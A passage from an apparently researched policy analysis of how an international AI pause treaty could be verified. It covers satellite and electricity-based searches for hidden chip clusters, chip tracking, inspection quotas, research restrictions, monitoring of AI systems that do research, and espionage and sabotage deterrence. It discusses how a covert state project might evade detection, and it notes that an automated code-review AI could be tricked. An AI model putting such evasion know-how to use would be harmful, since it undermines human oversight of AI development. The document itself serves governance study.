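| Visits | Very useful down to 100; some help at 16 | Same |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful down to 10,000; some help at 1,000; none below | Same |
| Electricity monitoring | Some help at 10,000 and above; none below | Very useful at 10,000 and above; none below |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Very useful down to 100; some help at 16 | Some help at every size |
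| Whistleblowers | Some help at every size | Very useful at every size |
| Watching the black market | Some help at 1,000; very useful at 100 and 16 | Very useful at 10,000 and below |
| Police stings | Very useful at 100 and 16 | Not used |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Some help at 1,000; very useful at 100 and 16 | Some help at every size |
| Location-tracking firmware | Some help at 100 and 16 | Same |

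These ratings are the drafters' judgments, and most are untested. They suggest that looking for buildings stops working once a cluster shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips. To find smaller clusters, investigators have to follow purchases and talk to people. Research from 2026 supports the ratings for satellites but casts doubt on those for electricity.

### Satellite and thermal images

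Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data center needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how this equipment becomes less conspicuous as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

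Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, though four is a very small number. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

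Satellites need no permission from the state they observe, and they expose site owners to scrutiny but hardly any private individuals. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a suspected state can close its airspace. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) find infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images lower, as a supplement to their six main layers of verification. That seems right for a search, because an odd-looking building gives inspectors a reason to visit, but images that show nothing unusual are weak evidence that a country has no hidden cluster.

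### Electricity records

Scher and colleagues think power monitoring helps only with clusters of 10,000 chips or more, whose substations and transmission lines are visible from above. Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that records from the American grid could reveal clusters as small as 16 chips. Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. That is as much as 20 average American households use, which nearly rules out hiding the cluster in a private home.

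A business could use that much without attracting notice, but its consumption would normally vary over the day. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average consumption divided by peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock and has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that each averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A computer model of the American building stock contained about eight such buildings among 492,000.

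Those two results differ widely. If the metered sample were typical, the country would have about 3,700 such buildings. Inspectors could visit either number of buildings, but most of the 3,700 would not contain a hidden cluster, since cold stores and telephone exchanges also use power steadily.

Utilities already run searches like this. Sacramento's utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster needs, and gave lists of them to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company looked for gaps between the electricity entering each part of its network and the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

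This method exposes far more people than satellites do, because investigators have to check every large customer's records to find the few that stand out. Readings taken every 15 minutes also show when a building is in use. Parshall says little about privacy but notes that American law protects businesses less than households against such searches.

The method's main weakness is that investigators have to trust the readings. Parshall's results are for a government searching its own country, and they exclude power generated off the grid. If China suspected a secret American government project, it would be relying on records from American utilities. Electricity records therefore work much better against private violators than against a covert state project, which Scher considers the most capable violator. They will also work less well as chips improve, unless an agreement stops chip development.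 Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, 10 megawatts would run about ten times as much computing as it does now.

### Following the chips and asking people

Sales records could help reveal a hidden cluster even if its building looked ordinary. AI Frontiers proposes that the leading chip producers hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total with the number of chips in declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. The scrutiny would fall mostly on companies: chip makers, server vendors, resellers and their customers. Wasil and colleagues would add customs records and have banks flag unusual purchases, which would let governments see more of a buyer's finances.

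Current records of who owns AI chips and where they are have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit a hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still a very high limit. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch had located data centers holding only 15 percent of them, although it had looked only for large data centers.

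Smuggling explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the middle estimate is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

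People can fill some of these gaps, because a data center needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as researchers. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators interview them. Whistleblowers can report a cluster of any size, and money may encourage them to do so. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million.

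A government might prevent its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. This is more intrusive than waiting for whistleblowers to come forward, because inspectors would question many people who know nothing about a hidden cluster, and would ask them about work that may be secret for unrelated reasons.

Visits can settle a suspicion about a particular building. Scher and colleagues say that anyone inside a large data center will recognize it immediately, and they suggest, for example, visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data center. Inspectors looking for very large clusters would have few places to visit. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that they would need to check for a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips. But inspectors would also see whatever else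 is in the building, which matters a great deal if the building is a weapons plant.

### False alarms and the inspection quota

Any screen that picks out suspicious sites will also pick out innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 sites with large power supplies and one of them hides a training cluster. A screen based on satellite images flags that site but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Investigators then have a list of about 101 sites, about 100 of which are innocent.

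At the MIRI draft's quota of 20 challenge inspections a year, foreign inspectors would need five years to visit every site on the list and would have about a one-in-five chance of reaching the hidden cluster in the first year. A stricter screen would shorten the list but might also exclude the site that holds the cluster.

A second source of evidence would help more than a slightly better screen. If sales records cleared nine out of ten innocent sites on the list, about ten would remain alongside the guilty one, and inspectors could visit them all within a year's quota. The records would help less if the country had many unregistered chips, because inspectors could no longer clear a site just for having no recorded sales.

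Domestic inspectors have no such quota and could visit all 101 sites in a few weeks. This would work well if the violator were a company or a criminal group, but it would not reassure a foreign government that suspected the inspectors' own government.

### Do several weak methods make a strong one?

No method is reliable alone, so most researchers propose using several together. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a government uses five methods and that each has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster in a given year. Each then has a 70 percent chance of missing it. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83 percent.

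The methods would probably not be independent, because the same careful planning could defeat several of them. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, and each method has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The other half are well prepared, and the chance is only 10 percent. Each method's average chance is still 30 percent, but the five methods together now find 97 percent of the careless projects and 41 percent of the well-prepared ones, or about 69 percent overall. The 41 percent figure matters more, since a powerful state's secret project is likely to be well prepared.

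Adding more methods of the same kind would therefore achieve less than the simple calculation suggests, because satellite images, aerial photographs and thermal readings all depend on the building looking unusual from outside. An informant inside the project is valuable because what that person knows does not depend on how the building looks.

### Training spread over many small sites

As training methods need less communication between chips, developers can split a run among more buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that training across many small sites makes any search based on site size less effective, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work can together make such training detectable again. To reach that conclusion, Rahman extrapolates from experiments much smaller than a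 frontier run.

The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, warning that large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade. But it also quotes a judgment that nobody yet knows whether training with little communication can keep up with the frontier. It cites a skeptic, Mueller, who sees AI as "just distributed computing". On this view, governments could regulate AI in general only by controlling all the world's networked computers, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best.

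Spreading a project across many sites, however, gives inspectors more chances to detect it, because they need to find only one site to uncover the violation. Parshall calculates how many random visits that would take in the United States if inspectors could not use electricity records to identify the sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips each, working for two years. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could house such a cluster. Fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within the two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

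The number of visits needed rises quickly for smaller runs, because there are fewer clusters to find. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall estimates about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 on assumptions less favorable to the inspectors. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single cluster of 16 chips could reach in about two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one such cluster among 235,000 sites in that time, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of them, or more than 110,000 a year. Random visits could plausibly enforce a high cap, but under the MIRI limit they would amount to inspecting nearly every sizeable business in the country.

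These calculations assume that inspectors recognize every cluster they visit. Inspectors would also have to show that a cluster was part of something illegal, since the MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. If they found 16 chips in a company's server room, they would have to learn whether those chips were working with others elsewhere, which means examining records or data that the company could otherwise have kept private.

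### The optimists and the skeptics

Those who think a hidden cluster would be found point to how much equipment and how many people a serious project needs. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Parshall adds that the 130 small clusters would need at least one or two people working full time just on repairs. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

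The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If 500 people knew and each had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year (both figures are illustrative), the chance of at least one report that year would be about 92 percent. With only 50 people, it would be 22 percent. Replacing some of the researchers with AI systems would shrink the group further.

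Whether a secret project could keep pace also depends on the kind of agreement. Under Plan A, declared projects continue to add computing power, so a hidden one falls further behind. Under a complete halt, declared projects would stop advancing, so the hidden one would not have to keep up with them. A hidden project with 1 percent of the chips that Epoch counted, or about 200,000, would be a minor nuisance under Plan A but could have a decisive advantage under a halt.

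The skeptics' best point is that a state can start preparing before it signs anything. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario assumes that the world will have many more chips by then. These estimates don't account for attempts to find the project once it is running, and Plan A says investigators would very likely find one that large. A member of the MIRI team guesses that a good search would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents in total, and that this number would fall as chips wore out. Those chips would not necessarily belong to one owner.

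A search also cannot prove that a country has no hidden cluster. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, and it runs a search that has an 83 percent chance of finding such a project if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 4 percent. If it expects the rival to be as well prepared as the careful projects in the earlier example, it can lower the estimate only to about 13 percent. Whether that is low enough to keep the agreement going is a political decision, and a government that finds it too high will ask for more access.

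The optimists have the stronger case on private companies and very large clusters. No firm or criminal group can control the power company, customs and the police at once, and a site with 100,000 chips leaves many kinds of evidence. For a state project with tens of thousands of chips, the published research supports only moderate confidence that it would be found, and Koopmanschap and Barten are right to expect that searching for hidden chips will fail before monitoring known ones does.

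A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day but would need about four months to reach 10²⁶, by the MIRI draft's arithmetic. A three-month investigation could therefore stop a 10²⁶ FLOP run before it finished. If the limit were 10²⁴, the banned model would have existed for most of those three months, and investigators would also have to find out who had copies.

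## Would AI researchers and software have to be monitored too?

The computing power a hidden project needs depends on its training methods, and controls on chips do not stop people from improving those methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

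The MIRI draft includes restrictions on research, although Scher and colleagues call these controversial and normally a bad idea. They mainly worry that steady research progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps, and another could come with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might also succeed with far fewer chips, and limits based on today's methods would then be of little use.

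### What Articles VIII and IX would do

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training them outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, remains unrestricted.

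A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list of banned activities is long to stop anyone from evading the ban by splitting a project among countries, as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. A professor supervising a thesis could therefore break the rules, just as a company laboratory could.

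The exemption for applications may be hard to apply. A technique that lets a hospital's model learn from fewer scans might also let a general-purpose model learn from less text. The draft restricts only methods that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut the computation required, so the division would have wide discretion.

Under Article IX of the draft, which covers verification, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers working near the boundary of restricted research, explains the rules, punishes violations, and takes reports from people who accidentally discover something prohibited. For international verification, the draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organizations,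 such as former AI developers.

A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but an engineer in Paris would still have to explain past and present work to two foreign powers. The draft sets no time limit on employment tracking, so someone who left AI to teach school mathematics could stay on the list for years.

### Why small experiments are so hard to find

The best evidence on how much hardware AI research needs comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the investigation of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher cites. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations behind the two models' main training runs and used the original paper on each to estimate the total computation in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible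 under a cap of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The 36 innovations include the transformer, whose inventors used a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100s and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in all. Eight of the much newer H100s could repeat all their experiments in about three and a half hours. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation, because they made existing calculations run more efficiently without changing the results. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

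These figures could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the researchers used more computation than Barnett could count. But they also had chips to spare and would probably have managed with fewer under a cap. The study doesn't cover closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or anything developers do after the main training run.

Eight H100s fit in one server, and even Parshall's search of electricity records is designed to find only clusters twice that size. Finding the server would prove little, because the MIRI draft lets people own one and use it for small training runs. An inspector would have to see the code or talk to the people involved to learn whether the owner was doing prohibited research.

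Testing an idea at larger scale is much easier to detect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) extrapolated from small experiments to frontier scale and estimated that better methods had raised training efficiency about 3,360-fold. Two changes accounted for a gain of about 1,300-fold: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. All the other changes together contributed less than a threefold gain. The benefit of both major changes depends on scale, so a researcher working in secret on one server could invent an advance as important as the transformer without being able to tell how good it was.

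Experiments have also been growing. Barnett found that the computation used to develop a typical innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required rose about twofold. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a search would find a cluster of that size. A researcher who had to hide might use less hardware, and Barnett suggests that a cap could push people toward ideas that need little computation.

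### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions but leaves open which research an agreement should ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared organizations, and five for checking declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher orders the mechanisms in each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. The table instead arranges the main mechanisms by how intrusive they are.

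| Purpose | Mild | Intermediate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | Whistleblower channels; public orders from leaders to obey the rules | Interviews with researchers and officials | Interception of communications; search warrants; polygraphs; sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organizations | Signed attestations; training for researchers; records on request | Automated code review; registration of research plans; review before publication | Resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secured rooms without personal devices |
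| Checking declared chips | Letting chips run only approved models | Review of training code and data | Automated reading of everything that users ask a model and it answers |
| Preventing spread | Better security at AI companies | Limits on training models that could do AI research | Secrecy for algorithms and data |

Attestations are among the cheapest measures. Five or more employees from different parts of a company would regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no restricted research, though Scher expects this to fail against a competent violator. In automated code review, an AI system would read all of an organization's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and report only suspected violations. Inspectors would learn few trade secrets, but they would need proof that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

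Publication review would intrude more on academic work. Researchers in high-risk fields would have to submit their results to the authorities before publishing them, and could no longer work in public code repositories, as many do now. Scher thinks automated classifiers could keep the review delay short.

A search warrant could cover someone's home, files and computers. Scher thinks warrants would often work because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, and suggests that they be approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A warrant at least requires some suspicion, but a sting could test people who would otherwise have done nothing wrong. Officials might pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepted, or as customers looking for chips to rent. Scher would use polygraphs as an added layer of screening. Scientists have not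 established that they work for this, but Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

Scher prefers milder measures to the harshest ones. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective measures against secret projects. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated code review and automated monitoring of inference, with people looking only at what the software flags. Scher also ranks reviewing training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods near the top.

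Inference monitoring fits least well with a narrow regime because it would scan the requests of everyone who used a model capable of AI research, whereas code review covers the staff of certain organizations. Companies could fairly easily add AI research to the misuse filters they already run, but they would find it hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the filters covered every chip.

Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and suppressing legitimate research, and secrets could leak. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by applying the rules badly. Scher considers the risk of such harms low for whistleblower channels, but says some other mechanisms would need extremely careful design.

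### How many people would this cover?

Scher and colleagues give several estimates of how many people might matter to AI research, and they differ by a factor of many thousands.

| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
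| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 896,000 staff at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of one online course |

Suppose officials interview each person twice a year and one interviewer can conduct 200 interviews a year. They would need 50 interviewers for the company staff, 700 for the conference attendees, and 100,000 for ten million people with basic skills. Most of the interviews in that last group would be pointless.

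Which of these numbers applies depends on the definition of restricted research. If it covers only methods for training frontier models, authorities can focus on a few thousand people at well-known companies. Article VIII also covers chip design and manufacturing, which would bring in much of the hardware industry. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the chip companies instead of their employees, because a small group could hardly build a chip factory alone.

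Research into other approaches to AI is the hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Instead of monitoring everyone with the relevant skills, a government could cut off funding and publication, and accept that a few isolated researchers might continue.

The ban itself would reduce the number of people who need watching, since most researchers want to have jobs and obey the law. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. For a workforce of 5,000, that equals 50 to 500 people working full time. Even 50 would be worrying if they all worked for one state project. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing power to develop a frontier model.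 The same number of people would achieve much less if they were spread over many countries without large clusters or legal funding.

### When AI systems do the research

These counts assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then not need to recruit rare experts, so a well-known researcher's disappearance from public life would no longer reveal it. Interviews and employment tracking would lose most of their value. Anyone with a capable model can also copy it, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

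Scher notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer moral and legal objections for AI systems than for people. An inspector could record every step of an AI system's work, which few democracies would allow for a human researcher. But the record would include users' requests, so it would contain some private information.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* tries to limit this problem by sorting AI use by risk. Systems that do AI research would run only inside audited research data centers, under special controls. Activity by systems working in other dangerous areas, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would be logged. Ordinary users could have unrecorded conversations, but only with models somewhat behind the frontier.

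Sorting models this way requires knowing which of them can do AI research, and nobody can yet reliably establish what a model can't do. Scher suggests keeping models from learning to do AI research in the first place, for instance by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring models to score low on tests of AI research. That would probably also make them worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses.

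### Models that anyone can run

An AI system that can do research threatens a halt most if its weights are already public, because governments cannot recall them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable disk and within the 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory that the MIRI draft allows in an unregistered cluster.

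Even a model that was never released is a problem, because its developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Training creates many copies of the weights across different chips, and developers save more along the way. A developer who wanted to keep a copy could extract one much more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would at least have to monitor the developer's inference and watch for leaks, which might already have happened.

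Having a model's weights also reduces the computation needed for further progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how developers can use an existing model to train another with similar abilities using much less computation, which might keep them below a legal threshold. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on older models, and under the draft's own assumptions, 16 unregistered H100s could use up that allowance in about ten weeks. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a model that could do dangerous research. If they act too late, they will have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

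### Could a halt rely on chips alone?

A halt could also restrict only hardware and leave researchers unmonitored. *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing. Governments would declare their chips and admit inspectors to data centers, but the inspectors would not need digital access to the clusters and would not see any algorithms. In the scenario, such a shutdown lasts about six months.

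The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support this approach, because if the biggest improvements come from working at large scale, a limit on scale slows research too. Stopping the leading companies would also cut off a source of ideas for everyone behind them. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. These numbers are based on assumptions about a scenario, not on measurements of any country.

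The strongest evidence against relying on hardware controls alone is Barnett's 2025 study, which found that half of a sample of important innovations needed no more than one modern server. Limits on large clusters would therefore leave plenty of useful research untouched. Barnett concluded that compute caps by themselves were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The AI Futures Project prefers another option for the years after a shutdown, when its plan would let research resume. Nearly all frontier research would be public, including code and experiments but not model weights. Anyone could check whether a company was following the rules, and companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms because they could not keep them secret. Everything researchers did on the research clusters would be on public record, but they would still be free to publish.

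Openness would also help secret projects. The group very roughly estimates that 67 percent of new algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders. Forbidding researchers and auditors to leave a secure site or communicate with anyone outside might reduce that to 14 percent, but it would be extraordinarily hard on them. Planned Obsolescence, which favors the idea of full transparency, acknowledges that it would wipe out enormously valuable company secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

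Chip controls alone are probably the better choice for a halt of a few months, because methods would have little time to improve and governments would not need to question or track anyone for their research. In a halt lasting several years, the parties would have to keep lowering the limits on training runs and unregistered clusters as methods improved. Governments that chose not to monitor a few thousand researchers could then end up inspecting many more people who own a server or two.

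## Could spying replace agreed inspections?

Every inspection in the draft treaties depends on a government letting the inspectors in. Intelligence agencies operate without that permission, and they will watch rival AI projects whether or not anyone signs a treaty. If they could see enough to verify a pause, there would be no need for foreign auditors in data centers or compulsory interviews with researchers.

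### What treaties protect and what they leave out

National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing that a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. As Scher notes, nuclear arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 authorize these methods and forbid the parties to interfere with them, for example by blinding the other side's satellites. The treaties also ban deliberate concealment, such as covering missile silos. Article X of the MIRI draft copies both bans.

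Human sources are people who pass on secrets from inside an organization. Cyber spying means breaking into computers to copy the information on them. Both usually break the law of the country where they happen, and arms treaties do not mention them. This is probably because a promise not to interfere with spies would oblige a government to stop catching them, and a promise not to spy would be impossible to check. Without either promise, each side can keep spying and arresting spies. The MIRI draft follows this practice. Oddly, its Article XII allows cyberattacks to sabotage a dangerous project as a last resort, but no article protects a cyber operation that only gathers information.

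Wasil and colleagues use the term more loosely, to cover any method that needs little or no access from the suspected state, including whistleblowers, bank records and electricity data obtained through espionage. A treaty that adopted their definition would protect activities that every government prosecutes.

### The case for relying on intelligence

Spying appeals to governments because it needs no vote on an executive council, and the government being watched does not have to hand over training code or admit a rival's officials. Intelligence agencies also already exist. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that they need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, since that is their job even when the stakes are low.

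Under Article X of the draft agreement, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on its own intelligence services, alongside the Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would have a division to receive tips from every party, but no satellites or spies of its own. Scher and colleagues say giving an international body that capability would be unprecedented, and they think it unnecessary because fear of superintelligence gives governments enough reason to look for violations themselves. No party would have to spy, though the draft encourages all of them to help detect dangerous work in countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not expect technical means to catch every dangerous violation, especially inside military facilities, so they add whistleblowers and inspections.

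### Espionage backed by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. Each great power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime in which the threat alone might persuade countries to police themselves.

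The regime needs a line that rivals can tell has been crossed. Hendrycks suggests the point at which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that progress toward that point is gradual, that developers cannot predict what their next model will do, and that foreign agencies know even less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to make threats about a line it cannot monitor to get the access it needs to monitor it. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers, which amounts to a compute cap enforced by sabotage.

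Sabotage also might not stop a determined rival. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a threatened state has little to gain by backing down, since halting its program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to an attack.

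Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, assuming the United States leads. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give a probability of about 25 percent. Even then, Delaney thinks the standoff's durability would depend crucially on verification, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first.

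Mistakes would be more dangerous here than under nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of a nuclear first strike, in which π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the cost of acting, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is one-half and 910 when π is one-tenth. Waiting is therefore safer for both sides when retaliation is more certain. In a race to AI that matches or exceeds humans at everything, the model assumes that the loser can no longer retaliate, so waiting is no longer safe and an ambiguous report becomes a reason to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the winner would gain so much, partly because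 rivals could steal its model. But a government can feel this pressure without being sure that it would lose everything.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They add that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but a weaker one for preferring it to a treaty with inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not really use it that way. They write that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, which could "eventually supplement unilateral espionage and sabotage techniques".

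Other analysts would rather reduce the harm a missed warning could cause. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, but it aims to avoid disrupting American AI progress, so it would not enforce a pause.

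### What Iran and Iraq suggest

Iran is the encouraging case, because outsiders twice discovered a secret nuclear site there and inspectors then established what was in it. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly named a site at Natanz, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visited the following February found a uranium enrichment plant under construction. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, inside a mountain near Qom, which their intelligence services had been watching for some time. Inspectors entered it the next month.

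Both plants took years to build, so even a late discovery came before they could produce material for a bomb. A large hidden AI cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit within days of starting up, so an agency would have to find it while someone was still buying the chips or wiring the building.

Intelligence agencies were badly wrong about Iraq. An October 2002 American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the March 2003 invasion, search teams found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had mistaken more frequent satellite photography of suspected chemical sites for increased activity there. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented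 the story.

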